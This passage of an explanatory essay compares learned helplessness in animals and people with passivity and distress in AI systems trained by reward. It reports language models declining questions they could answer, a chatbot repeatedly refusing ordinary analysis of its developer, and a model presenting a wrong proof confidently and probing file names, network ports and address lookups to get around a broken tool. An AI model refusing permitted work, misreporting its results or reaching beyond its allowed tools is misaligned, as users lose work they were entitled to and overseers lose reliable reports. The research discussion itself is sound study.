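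Researchers still apply criteria of this kind. Ferdowsian (2012) translated the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder into behaviours that an observer can recognise in chimpanzees. In sanctuaries, 18% of the chimpanzees met them, compared with 0.5% in the wild. A gap this large suggests that the criteria detect more than normal variation in chimpanzee behaviour. But the groups differ in history, surroundings and how closely people can watch them, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

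### Is passivity a dysfunction?

In 1992 the philosopher Jerome Wakefield argued that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, regardless of how common it is. A condition is harmful if it is bad for the individual by the standards of its society, which is a question of values. Whether it is a dysfunction is a question of fact, and depends on whether some internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do. A disorder requires both, so neither childbirth, which is painful but not a dysfunction, nor a harmless abnormality is a disorder.

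Helplessness in the shuttle box is harmful, since the dog sits through shock that one jump would end, but it is much less clear that it is a dysfunction. Struggling uses energy, can cause injury and may attract attention, and it gains nothing if the harm is unavoidable. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argued in 2000 that low mood may be similarly useful, because it can lead people to stop putting effort into goals they can't reach. The default-passivity account is consistent with this view, because on that account the yoked rat's brain may be working normally.

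Passivity the next day, in a different box, can be reasonable too. An animal that meets danger again soon after a long, inescapable one may do well to assume that the new danger is like the old one. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, just as a good smoke alarm sometimes goes off because of burnt toast. The mistake harms the dog, but that doesn't show that a mechanism has failed. Wild dogs and rats also never faced 64 or 100 electric shocks in a session, and a working mechanism can misfire in such an artificial situation.

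These experiments did not show that passive animals survived better or even used less energy, which weakens this defence of passivity, and it is easy to think of a use for almost any behaviour after the fact. The defence also fails to explain the dogs that jumped once, ended the shock and then went back to sitting through shocks. A system for matching effort to control should have responded when they found that they could escape, so these dogs are the best candidates for a dysfunction among the helpless animals.

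Liddell's sheep are a stronger example of disorder than the helpless dogs. A heart that beats twice as fast at night for months saves no energy, and a startled sheep that runs away from its flock is less safe, although continued watchfulness might protect an animal after a real danger. It is also hard to see how losing the 2:1 discrimination was useful to Pavlov's dog, though she regained it when she was retrained with easier ellipses.

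### Helplessness in people

In 1974, Donald Hiroto was one of the first to repeat the triadic experiment with people. One group of students heard a loud noise that they could turn off by pressing a button. A second group heard the same noise but could not control it, and a third heard none. All the students then put a hand in a small shuttle box, where moving the hand from one side to the other stopped the noise. The first and third groups learned this easily. Most of the second group sat and listened to the noise.

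Hiroto also told half of each group that the hand task was a test of skill and the other half that success depended on chance. Half of each group were "internals", whose questionnaire answers showed that they thought they controlled what happened to them, and half were "externals", who put it down to luck. Students told that the task was a matter of chance did badly whatever noise they had heard before, and externals became helpless more easily than internals. The experimenter's instructions could therefore have an effect like that of uncontrollable noise, which suggests that expectations matter more directly in people than the rat experiments imply.

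David Glass and Jerome Singer had found the same in volunteers who listened to a loud mixture of typewriters, office machines and people speaking foreign languages. Some of the volunteers had a panic button, which the experimenters said would stop the noise but asked them to avoid using. None of them pressed it, but they did as well on later tasks as people who had actually controlled the noise. In an experiment by Thornton and Jacobs, students sat through shocks they could have escaped, and 60% said afterwards that they had no control, so there was no point in trying.

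Hiroto and Seligman (1975) ran four experiments, each with three groups of students. Each experiment paired one kind of training, either noise or discrimination problems, with one test, either the hand shuttle box or anagrams. In the unsolvable problems, the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" regardless of the student's choice. In the anagram test, students had up to 100 seconds to solve each of twenty jumbled words. All twenty were jumbled in the same way, so a student who noticed the pattern could solve the rest almost at once. Both the inescapable noise and the unsolvable problems made students worse at both tests.

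An insoluble problem removes control, but it also makes people fail in front of an experimenter. Frankel and Snyder (1978) suspected that some students then stop trying so that a second failure won't look like stupidity. They gave students unsolvable problems and then anagrams. Students who were told that the anagrams were very hard did better than students who were told that they were moderately difficult. If the students had expected their efforts to be useless, hearing that the task was hard should have made them try less. A hard task gave them an excuse for failing, so it was safe to try. This explains the effect of unsolvable problems well, but it explains the effect of inescapable noise less well, because turning off a noise is not much of a test of intelligence.

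### From helplessness to depression

Seligman proposed in the 1970s that depression in people is a form of learned helplessness. Depressed people often do little, expect to fail and seem not to notice when they succeed. Miller and Seligman tested the comparison by giving the anagrams to students classed as depressed by their high scores on a questionnaire, and to other students. The table shows how many anagrams in a row each group had to solve, on average, before seeing the pattern.

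| | Inescapable noise first | Escapable noise first | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed students | 5.9 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Other students | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Without any noise, depressed students needed about twice as many successes as the others. They did about as badly as nondepressed students did after inescapable noise, as the theory predicts. Judging by the 4.2, a short experience of control seems to have helped depressed students see that they were succeeding. This resembles the treatment in which experimenters pulled helpless dogs over the barrier. But similar scores don't show that the same process caused them, since lack of sleep could also make a student slow to spot a pattern.

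The theory had an awkward gap as well. Depressed people often blame themselves, and it is strange to feel guilty about something one believes one could not control. It also didn't say why some people recover from a failure in an hour while others carry it into everything they do. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale revised the theory in 1978 to deal with both problems, in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*. They argued that a person who finds that their actions don't work asks why, and that the answer, or attribution, determines what happens next. They classified attributions in three ways:

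- **Internal or external.** A student who fails an exam may blame herself or the exam. If she thinks other people could have passed, she is likely to lose self-esteem. If she thinks nobody could have, she can feel helpless without it.
- **Stable or unstable.** If she blames a lasting cause, such as a lack of ability, her helplessness should last longer than if she blames a bad night's sleep.
- **Global or specific.** If she thinks she is stupid, the helplessness should spread to other subjects. If she thinks she is bad at algebra, it should stay there.

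On this theory, people who habitually explain bad events by internal, stable and global causes are the most vulnerable to depression. The revision reported no new experiment, but Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman had published a relevant one in 1976. Depressed students who failed at unsolvable problems did much better on later anagrams if the experimenters had led them to blame the problems and not themselves. Because the failure was the same, the explanation must have made the difference. Frankel and Snyder's idea about saving face also predicts this result.

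Critics objected to both the model and the evidence. Costello (1978) argued that the laboratory studies were open to other explanations and did not establish a link with clinical depression. Most of the "depressed" subjects were students with high questionnaire scores, which a person can get during a bad month. Depue and Monroe (1978) pointed out that depression is not one condition. Some patients are slowed down and others are agitated, so a model that mainly describes passivity has to specify which patients it covers. The attributional theory also moved away from the animal research, because dogs presumably do not attribute failure to a stable, global defect in themselves.

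Another difficulty for the theory comes from an experiment by Alloy and Abramson (1979), in which students pressed or did not press a button and then judged how much control they had over a green light. The theory predicts that depressed students will underestimate their control, but they judged it quite accurately, while the other students often thought they had control when they had none. A larger replication by Dev and colleagues in 2022 did not find that depressed people were more accurate, so the 1979 result is a weak basis for any claim about depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see things more accurately. But the replication also did not show that depressed people fail to notice control they have.

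There is better evidence that attributions go along with depression. Sweeney, Anderson and Bailey combined 104 studies of nearly 15,000 people in 1986 and found that depressed people were reliably more likely to explain bad events by internal, stable and global causes. These studies can't establish which came first, since a depressed mood may itself make people blame themselves. In 1981, Lewinsohn and colleagues had followed 998 people over time and found that those who became depressed had not had noticeably more negative thoughts of this kind beforehand. A later American project followed students who were not depressed at the start. Those with very negative ways of thinking were several times more likely to develop major depression over the next two and a half years than those with very positive ones. The project chose people from the extremes, and its measure included other negative beliefs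 as well as attributions. Its results support the claim that such thinking raises the risk of depression, which is much weaker than Seligman's original claim that depression and learned helplessness are the same thing.

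## Can reward training make an AI system passive?

Reward training can make an AI system passive. Researchers have trained language models that ended up declining nearly every question, including ones they could still answer, and simpler learning programs that settled into never winning anything. But these systems controlled their rewards throughout, so the cause differs from what made the yoked dogs helpless. The most direct test of lost control gave copies of one language model the same rewards, but only some copies' answers affected those rewards. Those copies later learned a new task faster than the others, which learned it about as fast as copies that had skipped the reward training.

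### How penalties for wrong answers lead to silence

Language models often make false statements with confidence, probably in part because of how developers score them. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses none, a model that guesses will outscore a model that declines when unsure. Developers can instead subtract points for wrong answers and give zero for declining. But Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that reward training with such a rule can produce abstention collapse, in which a model comes to decline nearly every question.

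Under this rule a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and no answer 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering brings on average:

q − λ(1 − q)

This is above zero only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 0.82, so a person who understood the rule would answer when at least 82% sure and decline otherwise.

A model in training does not work this out. It starts by answering nearly everything, and the algorithm shifts its probabilities a little after each batch of scored outputs. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Che and colleagues used these accuracies in a simulation. With a penalty of 4.5, the average scores are:

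| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.45 | −3.40 | −1.475 |
| Answer only the easy ones | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy is the best, but training on the hard questions lowers the learner's tendency to answer more than seven times as strongly as training on the easy ones raises it. Che and colleagues proved that a learner with a separate setting for each question still ends up close to the best policy. But a neural network uses the same weights for all questions, so when the hard questions make it less likely to answer in general, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. Meanwhile, the average score climbs from −1.475 towards 0, and a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

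Two things might be expected to stop the slide. The easy questions still reward an answer, and developers usually add an anchor, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Both depend on how often the model answers. If p is the probability of answering, the average push that the reward gives to the model's readiness to answer is:

p(1 − p) × [q − λ(1 − q)]

The anchor's pull contains the same factor, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 12,500 times smaller for a model that answers once in 50,000 tries. The anchor pulls harder the further the model has moved, but this increase is far too slow to make up the difference. The pulls of the reward and the anchor therefore fade together, and the model stays nearly silent. Reward training learns only from outputs that the model produces, so a model that has stopped answering, much like the helpless dogs that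 never jumped, rarely gets the reward that would teach it to start again.

According to Che and colleagues, the collapse happens only when answering everything loses points on average, the questions share part of the machinery that decides whether to answer, and declining is a separate action that the model can choose. Their proofs cover a simplified learner with four adjustable numbers, so they also tested real language models.

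### Questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on short factual questions. They restricted the first piece of each output to two options, one that began an answer and one that declined, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. The training questions included many that the model usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. They measured the effect on 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right.

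In all three runs, the median probability of answering these 500 questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to about 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When the experimenters forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so the training had changed whether the model answered but left its knowledge almost unchanged.

As a control, Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same random numbers and the same anchor, but removed the reward's influence on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. So the penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the size of the learning signal was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control.

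A single run with a larger model, of about 7 billion weights, ended differently. It collapsed by step 10 and hardly answered for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median returned to 1.0, but its mean reached only 0.65, so it still declined many of the questions. The theory predicts such a late recovery, but one run is weak evidence about how often it happens. The recovery also took thousands more steps of the same training, so the model would have remained silent if a developer had stopped at step 5,000. In dogs, helplessness usually faded by itself after a single session of shock.

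As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. It earns points for right answers and for confidence close to its real accuracy. After training, the developer decides how confident the model must be before users see an answer. The points for right answers are essential, because a model scored only on its confidence could do well by getting hard questions wrong and reporting near-zero confidence. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

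These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it does in commercial training. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to produce the collapse, both models belong to one family, and neither could decline in its own words. Other groups have used similar rewards, with a penalty of 1, and reduced false answers without making the model stop answering. Che and colleagues suggest that those groups used easier questions or gave the model documents to consult. Still, the first condition is probably common. On a 2025 benchmark of factual knowledge, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models listed scored below zero under a rule with the same penalty.

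### A collapse with control

A collapsed model, like a helpless dog, fails at a task it can do, but the model had control over the penalty throughout training. In the example above, it was penalized 80% of the time when it answered a hard question and never when it declined. Its choice therefore changed the probability of a penalty by 0.8, whereas the yoked dogs' responses did not change the probability of a shock.

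The collapse looks more like avoidance. A cat that never opened Masserman's food box could not find out that the air jet was gone. The model likewise gave up good outcomes to avoid bad ones, and then could not learn that some questions were safe. The model also resembles the students in Teodorescu and Erev's game who stopped exploring although they had control. Neither comparison requires the model to have anything like an expectation, because the formula for the push contains only the probability of answering and the average score.

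### Stopping when no penalty is involved

This kind of failure can occur without penalties. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained language models of 3 and 7 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared a reward that gave a point only if the answer matched the correct one exactly with a reward called F1, which gave partial credit for overlapping words.

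Training with F1 was unstable. The score sometimes dropped sharply, along with the share of questions the agent answered, but its accuracy on those it did answer stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They attribute it to missing and wrong answers both scoring zero, which let the agent skip the effort of reasoning without penalty.

Equal scores explain why training didn't push the agent back to answering once it had begun to skip answers, but not why it began. Answering could only gain points under either reward, and neither penalized effort, so answering was always the better policy on average. Noisy updates could have caused the first drop. The agent may also have run out of steps before finishing, since its outputs sometimes grew out of control under a different prompt.

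Xu and colleagues stopped the collapses with a small change to the reward, subtracting 0.1 if the agent did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. The larger agent's average accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% it reached with the exact-match reward. But under the new rule, a wrong guess earns more than admitting that the search found nothing, which may encourage the guessing that Che and colleagues wanted to discourage.

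Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, found a clearer example of the first drop in a much simpler program that bids in repeated auctions. A bid above 5 wins and earns more the closer it is to 5, while a bid below 5 loses and earns nothing. The program's bids started around 10, and training correctly lowered them towards 5. Then one update went too far and most bids fell below 5. When every bid in a batch loses, the simplest algorithm multiplies its update by zero, so the program stops learning.

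With one algorithm, reward rose substantially in all three runs, then fell to almost nothing and stayed there for the rest of the 500 training rounds. Limiting the size of each update kept the simplest algorithm at a high reward in every run, but a more complicated one still sometimes collapsed. Improvement had itself led to the collapse, even though the program could have won at any time by bidding more.

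### Shahid's trapped agents

*The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) uses the word "helpless" more directly. Its agents, which are not language models, learn by trial and error to cross a grid of 400 squares. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each ordinary step loses 0.01. Every move inside a five-by-five trap zone in the middle brings a larger penalty. Shahid reports that standard agents, and agents with an added reward for curiosity, entered the trap and stayed there for most of the 500 steps allowed. Across ten runs, both kinds almost never reached the goal.

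Shahid compares this with learned helplessness and proposes a remedy modelled on the rat's brain. One small network represents the dorsal raphe nucleus and produces a "helplessness" value between 0 and 1. Another represents the prefrontal cortex and can lower this value. When the value rises above 0.8 inside the trap, a separate module makes the agent take a random step, which counts as exercising control and suppresses the value. Agents with these additions usually escaped. They also escaped from two new traps, one in which 90% of moves failed and one that sent the agent back to the start.

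Shahid trained the network to predict, from the agent's last 50 moves, how much punishment the next 20 would bring. The helplessness value therefore measures expected punishment, not a lack of control. If such a network were given data from a rat in the wheel experiment and its yoked partner, it would make much the same prediction for both, though only the yoked rat becomes passive. The trapped agents also always had control, since their moves worked normally and every square in the zone was within three steps of the edge.

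Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out another gap in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Shahid compared agents of different designs in the same trap, but never compared a standard agent with an identical one that had not met the trap. The standard agents might have failed in an empty grid too, because a goal is hard to find among 400 squares. Without an untrapped agent as a control, like the dogs that Seligman and Maier never put in the hammock, we can't tell whether the trap made the agents passive.

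It is also hard to see how the remedy worked. Under Shahid's settings, a random step is meant to raise the control value to about 1, after which the value shrinks by half a percent per move. The module cannot act again until the value falls below 0.2, which takes more than 300 moves. An attempt lasts at most 500 moves, so the module could step in only once or twice per attempt. After early training, the standard agents already moved at random a tenth of the time, so one or two more random moves should not make much difference. A comparison agent that took the same number of extra random steps at arbitrary moments would show whether the helplessness value contributed anything.

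The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because Shahid's text lists it as 0.1 points a move and a figure lists it as 2. At 2 points, walking straight across the zone would lose the agent as many points as it would gain by reaching the goal, so avoiding the goal would be sensible.

An agent may also be passive because it has no choices left. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, removed one player's option to bet in a simplified form of poker, so that it could only check and then fold. Its average loss rose from about 0.04 to 0.93 per game within a few games, as its opponent learned to exploit it. The player recovered completely when Kujur restored the option, unlike the helpless dogs, which did not recover when a useful response became available.

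### A case study of refusals

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to refusals by an unnamed commercial chatbot. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean. The chatbot readily analysed other companies and organisations, but when Lee asked for the same kind of analysis of its developer or the developer's internal policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it had no access to internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and suggests that reward training had taught the model to hold back in areas its developer considered sensitive.

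Lee chose this conversation because it contained such refusals, so it can't show how common they are. Lee pressed the chatbot throughout, pointing out its contradictions and asking it to justify them. Each refusal stayed in the context and may have made the next one more likely. Asking the same questions in new conversations would have shown whether the pattern was in the weights or had built up during this conversation.

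The cause is just as uncertain. A model can refuse because of its training, because of instructions its developer places in the context, or because it has no access to the documents in question. Even if reward training was responsible, the model would have learned a discrimination, refusing one class of questions and answering the rest, from rewards that depended on its answers. Lee uses the term to describe behaviour and makes no claim about causes or about other models. Read that way, the study is a reasonable suggestion for what to look for, but it is not evidence that training produces helplessness.

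### Two copies of one model

The experiments described so far did not separate lack of control from punishment, low reward or lack of practice. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, separated these factors by applying the yoked design to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 600 million weights. The two subjects in each pair began as exact copies of the same model, which removes the individual differences behind Church's objection to yoking.

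In each game, a copy chose A or B twice. For the copy with control, B then A earned a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence earned one 10% of the time. The yoked copy got the reward its twin had just received, regardless of its own choices. For both copies, choosing B first reduced the reward by 0.2, to imitate the effort of pressing a panel. Each copy played 512 games, and the algorithm adjusted its weights after every eight. Before making the copies, Schulz had trained the model to prefer B then A, so the game rewarded a habit the model already had.

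Across eight pairs, the copies with control chose B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies most often chose A twice, which carried no penalty. They had become less active, much as the yoked dogs had stopped pressing their panels. This was reasonable, because B brought them no benefit.

Schulz then tested whether this history affected later learning. He cleared everything except the weights, so no copy had a record of its old games in its context. The copies had to learn a similar game with the letters X and Y, in which any of the four possible sequences could be the rewarded one. Schulz measured how quickly each copy's expected reward rose from its own starting level over 32 training steps, on a scale where 100 points meant a reward in every game.

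The copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. Part of this was relearning, because the advantage was largest, at 5.39 points, when the new game rewarded the same pattern as the old one. But the copies with control also learned faster when the new game rewarded the same letter twice, even though they began slightly behind. Both groups reached nearly the maximum after 16 steps, so the yoked copies were slower but, unlike the helpless dogs, never stuck.

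Schulz repeated the experiment from eight newly trained starting models and found an advantage of 3.02 points. Four starting versions of a model about three times as large gave 3.90 points, so the effect is evidently not limited to one starting model. However, the advantage was small and uncertain (0.61 points, with an interval that included zero) when the new game rewarded A then B, the sequence that every copy had been practising in a separate exercise.

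### Why the result is a benefit of control

A difference between the twins could mean that control had helped one or that its absence had harmed the other. Schulz therefore added reference copies, which did that separate exercise but got no rewards during the first stage. They correspond to the dogs that never went into the hammock. He compared the three groups on eight starting models, with new pairs of twins:

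| Comparison | Difference in learning (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned very slightly faster than the reference copies. They would have learned more slowly if lack of control had damaged them, and the interval extends to a deficit of only 0.22 points. The copies with control were clearly ahead of both other groups. In Seligman and Maier's experiment, the yoked group was the one that differed from the other two.

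The random rewards may still have done some hidden harm. The yoked copies also learned to avoid the penalty for choosing B, which could have helped them later and offset some of it. But any such harm would have to be small, because the total effect was so close to zero.

The original theory of helplessness predicts harm to the yoked copies, but Schulz found none. The result has something in common with the 2016 theory, which also attributes the difference to what the subject with control learns. But the copies got no shocks and have no stress response for control to suppress, so the experiment cannot test that theory's claim about passivity. Schulz regards the copies' gain as a second effect of control, one that comes from reward training itself. Nobody knows whether animals show it too, though the Colorado rats that beat unshocked rats in the contest for a warm spot may be an example.

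### The same answers with different rewards

The twins in the first experiment practised different sequences, because only one had a reason to keep choosing B then A. To find out how much this mattered, Schulz trained further copies on the answers that the copies with control had given, without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. Most of the advantage in the first experiment could therefore have come from practice.

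In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance and trained both copies of each pair on them in the same order. In every eight games, two contained B then A and two earned a reward. One copy always earned its rewards for the games with B then A, while its twin earned them for two games chosen without regard to the answers. Choosing B carried no penalty. The new task had three options, three turns, and a different layout and symbols, so the copies could not reuse the old sequence.

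The copies whose rewards followed the answers learned the new task faster than their twins in all 16 pairs. Their probability of the correct sequence rose 8.67 points more (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), averaged over the first eight training steps. Neither copy in a pair had chosen its answers, so "control" here means only that the rewards depended on them. This fits the definition by two probabilities, but the copies' situation is closer to that of the rats Feldman guided by hand than to that of a dog pressing a panel.

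The second experiment is better evidence than the first that the link between answers and rewards matters. It is weaker evidence that control helps, because it had no reference copies. Some of the 8.67 points may reflect harm to the copies with random rewards, which often pushed down their initial habit of choosing B then A. The copies with control also started the new task 2.92 points ahead. Schulz measured each copy from its own starting point, but a head start can still change how fast a probability rises.

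To find the source of the advantage in the first experiment, Schulz built a simplified mathematical approximation of each copy. It separates the answers a copy begins with from how a small change to its weights shifts them. Before any copy had trained on the four versions of the new game, the approximation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the real advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz gave both twins the same response to training and let only their starting answers differ, nearly all of the predicted advantage disappeared. Control had changed how strongly further training moved the copies, and a test of their current answers could miss this.

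The cause of the change is still unclear. Rewards that depend on the model's answers push its weights in a similar direction at every update, while random rewards push them in different directions that partly cancel out. Consistent pushes might therefore be enough to produce the change, even without rewards that depend on what the model did. Training copies on consistent corrections without rewards would test this, and the practice-only copies already provide some evidence for it. The models were also very small, and Schulz changed only part of their weights, for 64 updates, on a game with four possible outcomes.

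### Plasticity loss and the primacy bias

There was reason to expect the yoked copies to do worse than they did. A trained network can lose plasticity, meaning that it learns more slowly from further training. Schulz summarises research in which networks trained for a long time on changing targets became unable to learn new tasks. The loss was worst when the relation between inputs and targets changed over time. Rewards unrelated to a copy's answers are similar to such targets in that they also give the network nothing stable to learn.

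Schulz likely found no loss partly because he trained for only 64 updates, far fewer than the earlier studies. The yoked copies also had a stable exercise to practise alongside the random rewards. With thousands of updates, they might have fallen behind the reference copies.

Schulz and Scheuber describe a related effect called the primacy bias. Agents that Nikishin and colleagues trained by trial and error learned too much from their early experience and then learned the rest of their task worse. The effect was in the weights and lasted. The dogs' first session also affected what they could learn later, but the agents had ordinary control over their outcomes. Early training can evidently slow later learning whether or not the learner had control, so slow learning is poor evidence that a trained system lacked control.

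A network that has lost plasticity still produces outputs but learns little from the results, so it is not passive either. Che and colleagues' model, by contrast, kept its knowledge but stopped using it. Helpless animals had both problems, but in AI systems the two have so far appeared separately, under different kinds of training.

Developers often score a model's outputs with another model, or with tests that sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the answer, so part of the reward is already random. Schulz predicts that the larger this random part is, the more slowly the model will learn from later training. He suggests testing this in a real training run by shuffling the rewards for a growing share of the questions and then measuring how quickly the model learns something new.

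## Do AI systems break down under conflict or repeated failure?

Some language models write agitated or despairing text when training has taught them a wrong answer or when a user keeps rejecting their work. In a few cases their answers also get worse. The episodes described so far ended with the conversation or training problem that set them off. There is no good evidence that any spread to unrelated tasks, as the disturbance of Pavlov's dog did. Small models also tend to repeat an action that has just failed, mostly because they copy text, though the behavior resembles a neurotic fixation.

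A model can write that it is desperate and then solve the problem, or fail without any sign of distress, so researchers need to assess its expressions of distress and its task performance separately.

### A model that worked out 24 and wrote 48

The AI company Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each of its Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, describes "answer thrashing", in which a model's written reasoning switches back and forth between two answers. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also done this in training.

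In the example, a problem about the area of a triangle, the model reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it writes 48. It notes the mistake, works out 24 again and writes 48 again. It then writes complaints in capital letters and suggests that a demon has possessed it. The final solution derives 24 in one line and gives the answer as 48 in the next.

Anthropic traced this to a wrong answer key in the training material, which had earned the model more reward for 48 than for 24. An attribution graph, a tool for estimating which internal patterns of activity contributed to an output, linked the 48 to a pattern that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, described the problem as a classic geometry question whose standard answer is 48. Both results suggest that the model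 had memorised the wrong answer rather than reached it by faulty reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also reports thrashing over variable names in computer code, so a wrong key is not the only cause. Anthropic now thinks that any memorised sequence can cause it. The model tries to write one word but produces a more practised one, much as a person may keep typing an old password.

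Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty one. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress when people tried out Opus 4.6 in ordinary work, and it expects thrashing to be very rare outside training in both models.

Anthropic's later summaries are reassuring but too general to settle whether thrashing continues, because something that happens once in 10,000 transcripts would hardly affect them. The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the model as "very psychologically settled". The July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 summarises the model's apparent emotion during training as neutral to mildly positive.

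### What the emotion probes showed

Anthropic also looked for internal signs of emotion in Opus 4.6, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many patterns called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. A feature they associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning with no distressed wording. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reward-training episodes, more than ten times the implied rate of thrashing, so the feature is a poor sign of thrashing on its own.

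A frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes and also when the model was merely stuck. In one example, the model tried to evaluate an integral, I, and kept arriving at I = I. It called this another tautology, with two exclamation marks, and described the symmetry of the problem as "amazing". The text sounds more excited than distressed, so it is unclear what the feature tracks.

To build a probe for an emotion in Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded the network's activity on invented stories whose characters felt that emotion, and used the resulting pattern as the probe. Averaged over 40 cases of thrashing, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer and stayed high until it recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell when the wrong answer first appeared and rose again when the model recovered.

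The timing suggests that the error sets off a brief state. But these probes also respond to the emotions of other characters, such as the user or someone in a story, and they mostly reflect the current passage and what the model is about to write. The anger probe should therefore activate when a model is about to write an angry sentence, even if the error set off no such state. Comparing the 40 cases with transcripts in which a model corrected an error once and moved on would show how much of the rise is specific to thrashing.

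Artificially strengthening one of these patterns changes what a model does and prefers, so Anthropic calls them "functional emotions", meaning representations of emotions that influence behaviour. Anthropic does not treat the readings as evidence for or against conscious experience. It counts thrashing as one sign that it has not yet reached its goal of training models without distress, though it found no clear cause for major concern about the model's welfare.

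When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 before its release, the model named thrashing as a plausible source of bad experience, because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has computed. Anthropic considers such interviews imperfect, and in some of them the model had read drafts of the system card. Its comment is therefore weak evidence that it remembered or could observe any such state.

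### Thrashing and the impossible discrimination

Answer thrashing resembles Pavlov's circle and ellipse in that training set up a conflict and agitation followed. They differ in most other respects.

| | Dog with the circle and the ellipse | Answer thrashing |
|---|---|---|
| What conflicts | Two trained responses to nearly identical shapes | An answer that training favoured and one the model has worked out |
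| Can the subject solve the problem? | Not reliably | Yes, it often derives the right answer several times |
| Does the disturbance spread? | Yes, to an easy discrimination and to the room itself | Not seen in ordinary use, but untested on other tasks straight after an episode |
| Does it outlast the episode? | Yes, until retraining on easier ellipses | The agitation ends when the model recovers, but the pull towards the wrong answer remains |

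The model's conflict is between a tendency to answer 48, which reward training put into its weights, and the working that leads to 24, which exists only in the text it has just written. Anthropic can read the correct answer in the transcript, whereas Pavlov could only guess that his dog still detected the difference between the shapes. Norman Maier's rats, which hesitated at the locked window and jumped at it anyway, are a closer parallel in this respect.

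The lack of thrashing in ordinary use is fair evidence that it did not spread widely. If one wrongly marked problem had made the model agitated about mathematics in general, some users would probably have noticed. But a pilot test could easily miss a rise from no cases to one in 10,000. To find out, researchers would need to give the same unrelated problems to copies of the model from before and after training on the faulty answer key.

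Training may also preserve the agitation, because it can reinforce the reasoning that came before the answer. In the triangle example, the model finally answered 48, which the faulty key marked as correct, so the update could have strengthened the complaints along with the answer. Anthropic has not reported testing this, but thrashing is rare, which suggests that any such effect is small.

### Failure without a trained conflict

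Mythos Preview also showed signs of distress when it failed repeatedly at a problem for which it had no memorised answer. In one case Anthropic asked it to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The model soon recognised that the problem left out necessary information, but tried anyway. The reading on the probe for "desperate" rose as attempts failed, and fell when the model settled on a trivial version in which it set the free variables to zero. It reworked this version 56 times and then confidently presented a wrong proof.

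In another case, the model had to answer a simple question using a command-line tool that returned no output. It tried 847 times. The "frustrated" probe peaked within about the first dozen failures, while "desperate" built up slowly. The model tried to get information out through file names, network ports and internet address lookups, and in its code called one attempt a "desperate hack". Near the end, the "sorry" probe rose as the model wrote and rewrote an apology.

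The broken tool nearly fits the definition of an uncontrollable outcome, because the chance of getting output was zero whatever command the model ran. By the original theory of helplessness, the model had hundreds of chances to learn that its actions made no difference, yet it kept trying for far longer than was useful. This shows that uncontrollable failure within a context need not make a model passive, but it doesn't refute the theory, since it is one transcript and a model's weights stay fixed while it writes.

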